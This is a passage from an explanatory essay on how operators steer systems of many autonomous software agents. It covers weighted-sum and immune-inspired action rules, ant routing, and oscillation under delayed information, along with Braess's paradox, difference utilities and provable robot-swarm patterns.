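A cyber-entity applies the weighted-sum rule to each action separately. If the sums for migrating and copying both exceed their thresholds, it does both. Suzuki and Suda point out in *Adaptive Behavior Selection of Autonomous Objects in the Bio-Networking Architecture* that every action uses energy, so a cyber-entity could starve after performing several at once. The first action can also remove the reason for the second. For example, a cyber-entity may have reason to copy itself because its host is busy, but that reason disappears if it first migrates to a host that isn't busy.

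They proposed an alternative modelled on the immune system, which responds to a foreign substance, or antigen, by producing antibodies that match it. In their design, the current conditions act as the antigen and each possible action is an antibody. Each action has a "concentration", which is its priority. Links between actions raise or lower these concentrations, and each link has its own strength.

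Lee and Suzuki, in *An Immunologically-inspired Autonomic Framework for Self-Organizing and Evolvable Network Applications*, developed the idea into a system called iNet. In simplified form, an action's priority changes at this rate:

(support from other actions − suppression by other actions + match − 0.1) × current priority

The match is 1 if the current conditions call for the action directly and 0 if they don't. The program repeats the calculation 200 times. If no action has passed a set threshold by then, the agent performs the one with the highest priority. Otherwise it picks one at random, with better odds for actions of higher priority.

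Lee and Suzuki give an example with three rules. An agent copies itself if a neighbouring host has a heavy workload, migrates if its own host is short of resources, and dies if its energy is low. A link from copying to migration raises the priority of migration. If the neighbouring host is busy and the agent's energy is low, the rules for copying and death both apply. But with the link strengths in the example, migration gets the highest priority and the agent moves, which someone who read the three rules separately would not expect.

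The immune design prevents several actions from firing at once, but it gives an operator more numbers to understand. Even Suzuki and Suda's first small test had 20 antibodies, 42 links and 7 environmental conditions. They report that the program chose reasonable actions. Link strengths also change during an agent's lifetime. They rise after an action that improves the agent's fit with its surroundings and fall after one that does not.

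Lee and Suzuki tested iNet on a simulated network of 100 hosts. The workload followed a day's traffic at IBM's website, with peaks of 5,500 and 9,000 requests per minute. Four agents started on random hosts with random rules. The researchers' score gave equal weight to response time, the share of requests served, the balance of work among agents and the balance of resource use among hosts. The average score rose gradually towards 0.8 out of 1 with evolution and did not improve without it.

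The comparison is weak because the agents that did not evolve kept their random rules all day. It shows that evolution improves on random settings, but an operator would also want to know whether it improves on settings an engineer chose carefully. Higher mutation rates raised the score sooner but made it fluctuate more, so the researchers settled on a moderate rate.

### Three meanings of "goal"

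The weights in an agent's rule determine what the agent does in given conditions. People often describe them as its goals, but they don't specify a result. A cyber-entity with a high weight on demand adds up a few numbers and compares the total with a threshold, without working out where it would earn the most.

"Goal" can also mean a quantity that an agent is built to maximise. Suzuki and Suda (*Design and Implementation of a Scalable Infrastructure for Autonomous Adaptive Agents*) give staying close to users and living long as examples of a cyber-entity's goals. Wang and Suda write that cyber-entities try to maximise the energy they gain while spending as little as possible. This reasonably describes what selection favours, but the weighted-sum rule contains no such calculation. British Telecom's load agents do search for the best route by a stated measure.

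The third kind of goal is the operator's objective for the whole system. It can differ from both the weights and the quantity that each agent maximises, as Wang and Suda's second main test shows. In this test, cyber-entities could migrate, and users paid more for a nearby service, up to 400 units per request. Each cyber-entity could serve 20 requests per second and paid its host 700 units per second, so two well-paid requests per second covered its costs.

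At the morning peak, eight cyber-entities could have served all 150 users, but the population grew to 17. Whenever many users were near one cyber-entity, its request rate rose and it copied itself, even if others elsewhere had spare capacity. The surplus cyber-entities survived because each still received about nine requests per second on average and earned at least 200 units for a prompt reply.

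Over the day, the cyber-entities collected 792.3 million units and spent 279.5 million, while the benchmark, which was under central control, collected 790.0 million and spent 218.0 million. The cyber-entities' utility was therefore only 89.7 per cent of the benchmark's. The benchmark had an unfair advantage because it spent nothing on moving or copying, but Wang and Suda attribute the cyber-entities' extra spending to their excess population. The cyber-entities still did far better than six fixed servers, with a utility of 512.8 million against 8.8 million. Cyber-entities that migrated at random reached 80.2 per cent of the benchmark's utility, so the chosen migration weights added less than ten percentage points.

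Lee and Suzuki's simulation kept the operator's objective separate from the agents' criteria. The four-part score measured what an operator might want, but agents chose partners by energy earned relative to energy spent, energy gained per action and number of living offspring. The score rose because agents that served users well also earned more energy. Doubling the weight of response time would have changed the score but not the agents' behaviour. To change that behaviour, the researchers would have had to alter something the agents respond to, such as the payment for a quick reply. Designing such incentives to serve the whole system is a separate research problem.

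Wang and Suda regarded the excess population as a technical fault that better factors could correct. They may well have been right, given how much the shutdown factors had helped. But they were concerned that they had no mathematical model for predicting the whole application's behaviour from the rules of its cyber-entities. They had to run the simulation to find out what a new set of weights would do.

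## Why does setting each agent's weights not settle what the system does?

British Telecom's original load agents, which judged a route only by its fullest host, sent calls on needlessly long routes. Suppose a call can pass through one host that is 75 per cent full, or through four hosts that are each 60 per cent full. The load agent chooses the four, although this detour uses four times as much capacity. As more calls take the detour, the four hosts fill up and later calls fail.

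Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' improved agents minimise the sum of the squared loads instead. The single host now scores 0.75², or about 0.56, while the four hosts together score 4 × 0.6², or 1.44, so the agent takes the short route. It can still take a detour when the direct route is nearly full. If the single host were 95 per cent full, it would score about 0.90, and the agent would choose a route through two hosts at 60 per cent, which scores 0.72. With the new objective, the share of failed calls fell from 9.19 to 4.22 per cent.

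An engineer who checked any one of the original agents beforehand would have found nothing wrong. Its routes were the best by the stated measure, and the fault appeared only once many calls followed them. Changing the goal more than halved the failures, so operators can influence the system through goals, but it is hard to know in advance which change will help. The researchers found this change by watching the network run, and later work has looked for objectives that avoid such conflicts from the start.

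### Two hosts and late news

A small model illustrates how the same weight can work well on one network and badly on another, though it leaves out almost everything about a real system.

A hundred agents share two identical hosts, A and B. At each time step, half of the agents reconsider where to run and the rest stay put. The imbalance, d, is the share of agents on A minus the share on B, so with 60 agents on A and 40 on B it is 0.2. An agent that reconsiders chooses A with probability

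1/(1 + exp(b·d))

where b is its goal weight for finding the emptier host. If b is 0, the agent ignores the load and picks either host with equal probability. If b is 5 and the imbalance is 0.2, it chooses A with a probability of only 27 per cent.

Starting from 60 agents on A and 40 on B, 30 stay on A and 20 stay on B. Of the 50 that reconsider, about 13 choose A and 37 choose B, which leaves about 43 on A. The agents have overshot an even split, but the imbalance is smaller than before. The next two steps put about 55 and then 47 agents on A, and the number approaches 50.

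This assumes that agents know the current imbalance. Real networks have an information delay, the time between a change in the system and agents acting on news of it. If the news is one step old, the first step still leaves 43 agents on A. But at the second step, the agents that reconsider respond to the earlier report of 60, so they keep avoiding A although it is now the emptier host. The number on A drops to 35, then rises to 50 and 66.

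The general rule follows from adding up the two groups. Let a be the share of agents that reconsider at each step and k the delay in steps. The agents that stay put preserve a fraction 1 − a of the current imbalance. Those that reconsider divide between the hosts according to the imbalance k steps ago. Near balance the probability curve is almost straight, so the share of them choosing A minus the share choosing B is about −(b/2)·d(t − k). Together these give

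d(t+1) = (1 − a)·d(t) − (a·b/2)·d(t − k)

With a = 0.5, b = 5 and no delay, the right-hand side becomes 0.5·d(t) − 1.25·d(t), or −0.75·d(t). The imbalance changes sign at every step but loses a quarter of its size, so it shrinks toward zero.

With a delay of one step, the equation is d(t+1) = 0.5·d(t) − 1.25·d(t − 1). Substituting d(t) = zᵗ gives z² = 0.5z − 1.25, whose two solutions are complex numbers of size √1.25, or about 1.12. Small swings therefore grow by about 12 per cent per step. They stop growing once they are so large that most of the agents that reconsider already choose the same host. The number of agents on A then keeps swinging between roughly 30 and 70.

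The same calculation gives the largest safe weight for other delays, again with half of the agents reconsidering at each step:

| Information delay, in steps | Weight below which imbalance dies out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 |

The agents run the same program in every row, and only how quickly they receive information differs. An operator could test a weight of 5 on a fast laboratory network and see the load settle within a few steps, then see it swing endlessly on a slower network. Delay can also change from hour to hour, since messages and travelling agents tend to take longer when a network is busy.

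Making agents reconsider less often also helps. With a delay of one step, the limit on the weight is 2/a, where a is the fraction of agents that reconsider at each step. Lowering that fraction from a half to a quarter raises the limit from 4 to 8, but the system then responds more slowly to real changes in conditions.

The telephone simulations show that acting on old information can increase call failures, although they didn't measure swings of this kind. In some runs the researchers stopped the agents halfway through, so calls followed tables based on increasingly old readings. Failures under the improved load agents rose from 4.22 to 6.43 per cent, while those under ants without random movement rose only from 1.79 to 2.11 per cent. The difference fits Schoonderwoerd's view that load agents react too strongly to temporary conditions.

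### A boundary in a larger simulation

Brueckner and Parunak, in *Resource-Aware Exploration of the Emergent Dynamics of Simulated Systems*, found that delay combined with frequent decisions could also disrupt a much larger group of agents. Each agent in their simulation occupies one node of a network and picks a colour from a fixed set, trying to differ from its neighbours. Many practical problems have this form, such as giving nearby radio transmitters different frequencies. The agents don't travel, but like mobile agents they respond only to what they know of their surroundings.

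At regular intervals, each agent reconsiders its colour with a fixed probability. If it changes colour, it tells its neighbours, and the message takes a set time to arrive. Suppose two neighbours conflict because both are red, and one switches to blue. If the other also switches to blue before the message arrives, they conflict again. When this happens often enough, the whole system starts what Brueckner and Parunak call thrashing, where agents keep recreating conflicts that their neighbours had already solved.

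When Brueckner and Parunak raised the probability of reconsidering and kept everything else fixed, the system suddenly began to thrash. Near the boundary, some runs settled while others thrashed at identical settings. They attributed the difference to some feature of the individual networks that they had not yet identified.

Operators want agents to decide quickly because that solves the problem sooner, but agents that decide too quickly can start thrashing. The best decision rate may be just below the point where thrashing starts, and that point changes with the message delay and the kind of problem. Brueckner and Parunak recommend finding the highest rate at which none of the problems typical of a given setting leads to thrashing.

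Finding the boundary can take a great deal of computing. The model has nine mostly independent parameters, so trying ten values of each in every combination would mean testing a billion settings. In one search, the researchers varied only two parameters, the number of nodes and the number of neighbours per node. A full survey of their chosen region would have taken 121,810 runs. Instead, they used a search program that concentrated on settings where repeated runs fell into two distinct groups, a sign that the boundary was near. The program found the boundary in 20,046 runs, and smaller surveys later confirmed the result. The researchers expected a better-tuned version to need at most a tenth of the computing of a full survey.

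### Computational ecologies

In the late 1980s, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, physicists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, developed a general theory of such systems, which they called computational ecologies. Jeffrey Kephart worked with them on the mathematics.

The theory assumes a large number of agents that choose among resources, such as hosts, without a central controller. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments and picks the resource that seems to offer the best payoff, for example the quickest service. The payoff depends on how many other agents use the same resource. The agents' information is imprecise and also out of date. For each resource,

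df/dt = α(ρ − f)

where f is the share of agents using the resource, α is the average rate at which an agent reconsiders, and ρ is the probability that an agent reconsidering now would choose that resource. If 30 per cent of agents use a host and half of those reconsidering would choose it, its share rises. The share stops changing when f and ρ are equal.

The delay enters through ρ, which depends on an earlier state of the system. The two-host model is a discrete-step version of this equation, with a in place of α. A low weight b has the same effect as great uncertainty about payoffs, because both make agents respond only weakly to a difference between the hosts.

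With two resources and no delay, the equation always settles. With a delay, it can oscillate if the agents respond strongly enough. For two identical hosts and a weight of 5, oscillation begins once the news is older than about 0.87 of the average time between an agent's decisions. The age of the news matters relative to that time, so news that is ten seconds old can destabilise agents that reconsider every second but not agents that reconsider once a minute.

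If each host simply becomes less attractive as it fills up, the oscillation is regular. More complicated payoffs can produce chaos, meaning irregular behaviour that never repeats and is so sensitive to its starting point that long-range prediction fails. This can happen when a few agents on the same host save each other time, for instance by sharing results, but a large crowd slows everyone down.

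Hogg and Huberman found that a mixed population of agents could settle under conditions that made a uniform one chaotic. In their scheme, types of agent that did well became more common, and the resulting mixture damped the swings.

The two-host model helps explain why a mixture can be steadier. If all the agents act on information two steps old, the imbalance dies out only for weights below about 3.1. If half act on information one step old and half on information three steps old, the average delay is the same, but the limit rises to about 4.9. The two groups respond at different times, so their reactions partly cancel.

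Differences in taste can have a similar effect. Suppose that when the hosts are equally full, half of the agents choose A 88 per cent of the time and the other half choose B just as often. Each host still gets half of the agents. But a small difference in how full the hosts are changes few agents' choices, so the population responds like identical agents with a weight of 2.1 instead of 5, which is well below the limit of 4 for a delay of one step.

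Varying only the agents' weights does not make the system more stable near balance, because its behavior there depends on the average weight. An equal mix of agents with weights 4 and 6 is as unstable as a population in which every agent has weight 5.

### When agents become alike

Diversity can also disappear while a system runs. In *Cooperating Mobile Agents for Mapping Networks*, Minar, Kramer and Maes (1998) simulated mobile agents that explore a network of 250 nodes and 2,522 links. At each step an agent records the links at its current node, copies whatever the other agents there have learned, and moves to a neighbouring node. A run ends when every agent has a complete map.

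The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next node. "Random" agents choose any neighbour. "Conscientious" agents prefer a neighbour they have never visited, or else the one they visited longest ago. They consider only their own travels, even though their maps include what other agents have told them. "Superconscientious" agents also prefer unexplored nodes, but they consider both their own travels and what other agents have told them.

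The researchers tested populations of 1 to 100 agents, with 400 runs for each setting. A single random agent took 5,300 steps on average to map the network, while a single conscientious agent took 480. The conscientious agent was also far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 101 steps, compared with 3,500 for the random agent. A lone agent receives no information from others, so the superconscientious rule makes no difference to it.

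In larger groups, cooperation greatly improved performance, but agents that consistently behaved alike duplicated one another's work and slowed the group down. For example, when two superconscientious agents meet and share everything they know, they have the same information about which nodes remain unexplored. They are also at the same node and follow the same rule, so they are likely to head the same way. Two conscientious agents also share what they know when they meet, but each still chooses its next node based on its own travel history. Minar and colleagues describe preserving this diversity as a major challenge, because agents that learn from each other tend to become more alike.

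In the simulation, giving each agent more information to act on could make the group waste more of its effort. Outdated information cannot explain this result, because communication was instantaneous and free, the network never changed, and the agents' information was always correct. The agents also could not slow one another down by crowding onto a node.

Lazer and Friedman found a related effect in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*. In their model, agents work on a complex problem, and the less successful copy the more successful. The faster information spread, the better the group did at first and the worse it did in the long run. When information spread slowly, the agents explored different solutions for longer, so the group searched more thoroughly.

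Faster communication steadies the two hosts but eventually does harm in Lazer and Friedman's model, because the tasks differ. Agents sharing hosts need to know where there is room now, whereas agents searching for a solution benefit from not all looking in the same place. An operator therefore can't assume that faster communication will help every group of agents.

### Three separate obstacles

An operator might fail to get the result it wants because a weight's effect is hard to compute, because the effect depends on conditions the operator doesn't know, or because no choice of weights would produce that result. These problems call for different remedies, though people often treat them all as unpredictability.

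Plenty of evidence shows that effects are hard to compute. Brueckner and Parunak give the example of a factory's conveyor system in which each agent controls one segment. The agent moves items from the entrances to the exits, and prefers to send items of the same type to the same exit as before. Many segments working together sort the material reliably, but even this simple rule is hard to analyze mathematically. Wang and Suda had the same difficulty with their cyber-entities. Prediction is still possible, but it takes a lot of computing power. If a simulation resembles the real system closely enough, an operator with that power can try the weights there first.

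Unknown conditions are a more serious problem, because a million simulated runs with the wrong message delay may all give the wrong answer. The thrashing agents and the two-host model both show how much can depend on the delay. With Schoonderwoerd's telephone ants, the effect of random movement depended on the layout of the network and the system's history. On the 30-host network, with an unchanged pattern of calls, letting ants move at random 5 per cent of the time slightly increased failures. On a small network with three middle hosts, when the ants had run for 50 steps before the first calls, making a quarter of their moves random hardly mattered, with 8.2 per cent of calls failing instead of 8.4. When they had run for 5,000 steps, making only a tenth of their moves random cut failures from 15.1 to 8.2 per cent, because without random movement the tables had usually frozen with one of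 the three hosts unused. These figures, too, are averages of only five runs.

An operator that doesn't know how long its system has been running undisturbed, or what the traffic will look like next month, can't use such results to choose the best amount of random movement. It could measure the conditions and adjust the setting as they change, but those adjustments would also depend on delayed information.

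The evidence for results that no weights can reach is much weaker, although such results certainly exist for particular rules. In the two-host model, suppose host A is the larger machine and the operator wants it to hold 70 of the 100 agents. If the agents compare only the number of agents on each host and favour the host with fewer, the only resting point is 50 on each, whatever the weight. The operator would have to change what the agents measure, for instance by having them compare the percentage of each host's capacity in use.

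Ant-based control has a similar limit. A host sends all new calls for the same destination to the neighbour with the largest entry in its pheromone table. Changing the strength of the ants' marks can alter which neighbour that is, but it can't make the host split those calls 60/40 between two neighbours at the same moment. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggested choosing routes for calls at random according to the table's probabilities, which would remove the limit by changing the routing rule.

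In both cases, a designer who notices the limit can remove it fairly easily. None of these studies shows a result that an operator wanted but that no choice of weights could have achieved. The original load agents come closest, since their objective ignored route length and had no weight for it. But the researchers chose the agents' other settings, such as how many past readings a parent agent averages, from experience with earlier runs, and better settings might have recovered part of the gain without a new objective.

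### Systems that respond smoothly

In many systems, a small change in a setting has a small effect over a wide and useful range, so an operator can start with cautious values, change them gradually, and watch the results. Sudden boundaries make good research subjects, so the research can make adjustments seem riskier than they often are.

For example, after their mapping study, Minar and colleagues simulated routing among 250 radio nodes that moved slowly, so links kept forming and breaking. Mobile agents travelled between the nodes and wrote the routes they discovered into the nodes' tables. The researchers measured the share of nodes with a working route to at least one of nine gateways to the outside world.

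With 100 agents that each remembered 25 steps of their travels, about 79 per cent of nodes had such a route, and the figure usually stayed between 73 and 84 per cent as the network changed. These agents preferred the neighbour they had visited longest ago, while agents that moved at random achieved about 65 per cent. Adding agents or lengthening their memories improved the result, but with diminishing returns. Adding agents also made the network more stable, while longer memories had little effect on stability.

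More agents and longer memories both add traffic, so the researchers also looked for the best combination at a fixed level of traffic. They estimated that moving 100 agents with 25 memory entries each takes 345,600 bits per step. For the same traffic, the network could support 30 agents with 88 entries each or 450 agents with 4. The best combination they found was 135 agents with 18 entries, not far from the original 100 with 25. An operator could have found it by making small changes and keeping those that helped.

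The results show that a system of many interacting agents can respond to its settings in an orderly way. But those settings were the number of agents and the length of their memories, not goal weights, and all the runs used the same network with the same movements. Changing goal weights might therefore have less orderly effects, and the best combination of settings might differ on another network or with other movements.

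The two-host model also has a smooth range. When half of the agents reconsider at each step, any weight below 2 is safe, however old their information is. An operator that doesn't know the delay could keep the weight below 2.

A lower weight leaves the load less evenly balanced when the hosts are not equally busy to begin with. Suppose host A also runs fixed programs that add as much load as 30 of the 100 agents. With a weight of 2, agents move to B until the difference between the hosts has shrunk from 30 agents' worth of load to about 15. A weight of 4 would reduce it to about 10, and a weight of 5 to about 9. But when the agents act on information that is one step old, a weight of 5 causes lasting swings much larger than the difference it was meant to remove.

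## What can an operator change, and how much control does it give?

An operator can adjust more than goal weights. If it owns the hosts, it can change what happens to agents there. It can also change how many agents there are, give them a different quantity to maximise, or impose rules that no agent may break. Some designers instead start from the result they want and look for local rules that will produce it.

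### Changing the hosts

In Schoonderwoerd's telephone network, busy hosts delayed the ants passing through them. An operator could steer calls away from busy hosts more strongly by doubling every delay, without changing the ants. The longer delays would affect every ant that passed through, including any written by someone else.

A longer delay changes the routes only because an ant's marks depend on its age. British Telecom's load agents read each host's free capacity directly, so delaying them would only make their readings older. Similarly, a host can charge agents more for processor time, but an agent with no weight on cost won't respond to the price until its account is empty.

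An operator can also decide how quickly marks fade. Schoonderwoerd's pheromone tables have no separate fading rate, since an entry shrinks only when another entry in its row grows. If each host instead weakened every mark by 1 per cent per time step, a mark would lose half its strength in about 69 steps. At 10 per cent, it would take fewer than 7. If an agent uses a route only once every 50 steps, about 61 per cent of its mark remains at the next visit under the slower rate, and about half of 1 per cent under the faster one. Slow fading keeps little-used routes on record, but it also preserves marks on routes that have since filled up, so the best rate depends on how fast the traffic changes.

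Access limits don't depend on how an agent makes its choices. Telescript's permits, for example, capped the resources an agent could use. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) describes similar protection in Java, then new. The host confined a visiting program to a restricted environment and checked its code before running it. One book stated that no such program could steal information or damage a computer, but users soon found security flaws. Access limits can therefore fail when the host software that enforces them is flawed.

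In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert discuss a related problem from research on footpaths. People crossing a field tend to follow trails that earlier walkers have worn, so a planner can influence where they walk by choosing where to lay paving. Tumer and Wolpert expect this approach to have limited use in designing systems of agents, and doubt that it would scale to large systems or work without a lot of manual adjustment.

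### Changing the number of agents

*Ecology Based Decentralized Agent Management System*, by Peysakhov, Cicirello and Regli, describes a system that uses the supply of work to regulate the number of agents, since too few leave work undone and too many burden the network. Each unfinished task carries food points, which an agent collects by completing the task. The agent uses up food at a constant rate, moves to a random host after each task, and dies if it runs out of food. An agent with plenty of food can divide in two. A host with a lot of uncollected food can create a new agent, so the population can recover even if every agent dies.

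If every host produces food at the same rate and every agent eats at the same rate, the population should settle at

number of agents = number of hosts × (food produced per host / food eaten per agent)

In the main simulations, each host produced 1 unit of food per time step and each agent ate 5, so 35 hosts could support 7 agents. If there are fewer than 7, food accumulates and more of them reproduce, and if there are more, some starve. To have 5 agents instead of 7, the operator would raise each agent's consumption from 5 units to 7.

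The researchers avoided a sharp threshold for reproduction because one could make the population oscillate. An agent with less than 400 units of food never reproduced, and an agent with more than 1,200 always did. Between those limits, the probability of reproducing rose linearly with the agent's food.

Each of the four network sizes had 15 trials of 90,000 time steps, and every trial started with a single agent. On networks of 35, 23 and 15 hosts, the population stayed close to its targets of 7, 4.6 and 3 agents. On 8 hosts, where the target was 1.6, the agents sometimes died out. The hosts then created new ones, but the population usually overshot the target and fluctuated for a while before settling.

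In another test, the number of hosts changed abruptly from 23 to 15, then to 8, and finally to 35. When a host shut down, the agents on it died, and new hosts started with no food or agents. The population still followed its target closely, except when there were 8 hosts.

Slow connections made the population vary much more. When the researchers increased the time needed for a move from 1 step towards 16, some agents could not reach new food in time, so the population repeatedly died out and recovered. An operator watching only the average population would have missed this, because the average stayed within 10 per cent of the target.

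These results show good control over the number of agents, and the formula explains why. But Peysakhov and colleagues did not test whether that number was right for the work. In Wang and Suda's system, for example, surplus cyber-entities survived because they still earned more than they spent. An operator who controls population through food or money has to set the payments so that agents can survive only when they are needed. Peysakhov and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and hoped to develop a mathematical model for tuning them better.

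### Changing what agents try to achieve

In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer (1999) of NASA's Ames Research Center describe choosing objectives for agents that learn from rewards as an inverse problem. The designer starts with a score for the whole system and asks which individual objectives would lead the agents to raise it. A software designer can choose an agent's objective from scratch, whereas a government that wants to change how companies behave has to work with the wishes people already have.

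An operator can reward every agent with the system's score, so that no agent gains by harming the system. In a large group, however, an agent then struggles to learn what its own actions achieved. If a thousand agents each move the score up or down by one point at random, the combined effect of any 999 is typically about 32 points, which hides the effect of the remaining agent.

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is the difference utility, which rewards an agent with the system's score minus the score the system would have had without that agent's contribution:

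D = G(everyone) − G(everyone except this agent)

The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so if a different action would raise the system's score by 3 points, it would also raise the agent's reward by 3 points. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents, because their actions affect both terms.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, illustrate the problem with two computers, X and Y, that each send one packet of data through router A or router B. In their example, Y has already chosen B. Sending X's packet through A would cost 5 units, while B costs 2 units per packet when it carries one packet and 4 when it carries two. If X considers only its own packet, it chooses B, because 4 is less than 5, and the total cost is 8. If X had chosen A, the total would have been 5 + 2 = 7.

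Since a lower system score is better here, X should minimize the difference. Without X's packet, the total would be 2. X's contribution is therefore 7 − 2 = 5 if it uses A and 8 − 2 = 6 if it uses B, so it chooses A, which is also better for the system. The 6 consists of 4 units for X's own packet and 2 extra units that it adds for Y.

The example also shows that individual objectives can conflict with the system's score even when they add up to it. The total cost is X's cost plus Y's, but X can lower its own cost in a way that raises Y's by a larger amount.

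Researchers now use the same idea to train groups of language models. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, study systems in which several models produce answers and only the selected answer earns a reward. They prove that rewards based on each agent's contribution push the system in the same direction, on average, as a shared reward, so they can only help by reducing noise. In training with nine agents, the system learned faster with such a reward than with the shared one, and the reward still worked at twice the learning rate.

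### Braess's paradox

Adding a road can make everyone's journey slower if each driver chooses the route that is best for them alone. This is Braess's paradox, and it affects data networks as well as traffic.

In Wolpert and Tumer's example, two highways connect the same two towns. Each has a narrow section, which costs every traveller 10 units per person using it, and a long section, which costs 50 units plus 1 per person using it. The narrow section comes first on one highway and last on the other. If six people split evenly between the highways, each traveller's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83 units.

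A new road now joins the two narrow sections, so that travellers can avoid both long ones. Its cost is 10 units plus 1 for each person using it. The first traveller to leave the first highway for the new road has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But this adds a fourth person to the second highway's narrow section, which raises the cost by 10 for each of the three people already on that highway. The cost falls by 1 for each of the two who remain on the first highway. The total cost rises from 498 to 524.

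Others have the same reason to switch, until two people are using each of the three routes and everyone's travel cost is 92. No one can then lower their own cost by switching alone, since a traveller who went back to one of the original highways would have a cost of 93.

Difference utilities prevent this by scoring each traveller on how much they add to the total cost. Without the first traveller, the other five would have a total cost of 393. The first traveller therefore adds 498 − 393 = 105 on the old route and 524 − 393 = 131 on the new road, so they stay on the old route. The other travellers make the same calculation, and each traveller's cost stays at 83. They would still use the new road when it helped. For example, it would reduce the cost for somebody travelling alone from 61 to 31.

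Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks with 5 to 18 routers. In the comparison system, each router had data on the recent load on every other router and sent its packets by the lowest-cost route. In the other, routers learned from an approximate difference utility, estimating the effect of each choice from the most similar case in their records. The table gives the average cost per packet on a network with the same layout and cost formulas as the highways.

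| Traffic | Cheapest route, without new link | Cheapest route, with new link | Difference utility, without new link | Difference utility, with new link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In light traffic, the new link helped both systems. At the highest traffic level, the link raised costs by 21 per cent under cheapest-route routing and by less than 2 per cent under the difference utility. Results on other networks were similar. Across all the tests, cheapest-route routing cost up to 32 per cent more than the learning system, though the largest gap came from one of the simplest networks.

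In these runs, however, a version of the program that knew every router's load helped the learning routers by making some of their decisions. Wolpert and Tumer set the amount of help at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (every decision). Without this help, the learning routers did about as well as cheapest-route routing on the highway network and worse on the largest network. The experiments are better evidence for the choice of objective than for the claim that routers can learn to pursue it from limited information.

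### What the operator has to know

To compute a difference utility, an operator needs a formula for the system's score that also works for situations that never occurred. In the two-router example, the operator must know that Y's packet would have cost 2 units if X had not used B. The calculation removes X's contribution and leaves everything else unchanged, so the operator doesn't have to predict how Y would have behaved without X.

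The operator also has to know what each agent's choice affects. Wolpert and Tumer's proof requires the calculation to remove the choice and all its later consequences. Their routing program approximated this by removing all traffic to the same destination in the current batch of packets and ignoring any effect on later batches. They called the approximation "rather poor" and expected a better one to improve the results. The program didn't need a central computer, because each router could calculate its own part of the score and pass it on through the network.

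Such a calculation would be much harder for the telephone ants, because many of them change the same tables and a call may fail much later. To find one ant's contribution, the operator would probably have to run the simulation again without it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to divide credit when training language models, notes that difference rewards require either such a rerun or a model that approximates it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) finds that the straightforward method takes too much computation when models produce long outputs, and proposes estimates that need less.

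With an exact difference utility, an agent cannot gain by harming the system if it changes its action while the others keep theirs. But when many agents respond at once to the same outdated information, they can still overshoot, as in the two-host model. The method also doesn't correct a badly chosen score, so if the operator's score leaves out something that matters, the agents will leave it out too.

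An operator can't give a new objective to agents that belong to other people, but it can sometimes charge them for the harm they do. In the two-router example, a toll of 2 units at B would raise X's cost there from 4 to 6, so X would choose A. To set the right toll, the operator needs the same information it would need to compute the difference utility.

### Starting from the desired result

Several researchers have tried to derive local rules from the result they want. One approach, borrowed from physics, is to shape the forces between agents so that the desired arrangement has the lowest energy. The agents would then settle into it without a plan, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Tumer and Wolpert point out that the difficult part is expressing an arbitrary goal as a quantity that the system will minimise and that depends on things the designer can adjust.

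The method has worked for groups of robots that attract one another at a distance and repel one another when close. *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms* (Coppola, 2021) reviews research by Izzo and Pettazzi, who tuned these forces so that the robots settled into a chosen pattern. But every robot had to sense all the others, and the method produced only symmetric patterns. From some starting positions, the robots settled into an unwanted pattern.

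*Swarm Engineering* (Kazadi, 2000) proposed finding a condition that guarantees the goal before designing any behaviour. Suppose robots have to gather scattered objects into one pile. A designer might first show that a single pile will form if larger piles always tend to gain objects from smaller ones, and then look for robot behaviour that has this effect. Any behaviour that meets the condition will do, so the designer can choose the one that uses the fewest resources or is fastest. Kazadi derived a condition for this task, both for an idealised case and for one closer to real robots.

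Meeting the condition does not always make a system robust. Kazadi also studied the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An existing method based on artificial ants met the condition Kazadi had derived for the problem, but random fluctuations could still spoil its results. A new method reliably found the shortest trip on a few standard test problems. For a third task, in which robots track an odour plume to its source, Kazadi found no satisfactory theory to start from.

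*Optimization of Swarm Behavior Assisted by an Automatic Local Proof* (Coppola and de Croon, 2018) describes a method that can prove that a group of robots will form a chosen pattern. The robots are identical, have no memory and cannot communicate. Each one knows only which way is north and which of the eight squares around it contain other robots, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible views.

The designer lists what each robot would see in the chosen pattern, such as a triangle of four robots. A robot that sees one of these views stays where it is. Otherwise it moves at random, but never in a way that could cause a collision or split the group. The pattern is complete when every robot sees one of the listed views.

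The robots could all stop in the wrong pattern, or they could keep moving forever without reaching the right one. A computer program checks for the first problem by searching for other patterns made up of the same views. For the second, it checks five conditions. One requires a chain of possible changes from every view to each desired view. Another requires that a robot that cannot move, or has no reason to, becomes free to move when a new neighbour arrives, unless it is completely surrounded. Because these five conditions concern only the 256 views, checking them takes no longer for a hundred robots than for four.

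If a pattern passes, the robots will eventually form it from any starting arrangement in which they are all connected. The designer can prove this even though no robot has a description of the whole pattern. Operators can therefore control some emergent results without relying on trial and error.

But the proof depends on strong assumptions. The robots move on a flat grid in separate time steps, share a common sense of direction, and detect their neighbours accurately. In the 2018 version, only one robot moves at a time. Coppola also tested the method on simulated drones with realistic flight and imperfect sensors. The proof does not cover these conditions, but the drones could still form patterns.

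"Eventually" can also mean a long time, since even small groups needed hundreds of moves to form simple patterns, and the number appeared to grow exponentially with group size. Coppola and de Croon then used a search program to remove unnecessary moves and adjust the probabilities of the others while keeping the proof valid. This made some groups orders of magnitude faster, but the search became difficult for larger groups.

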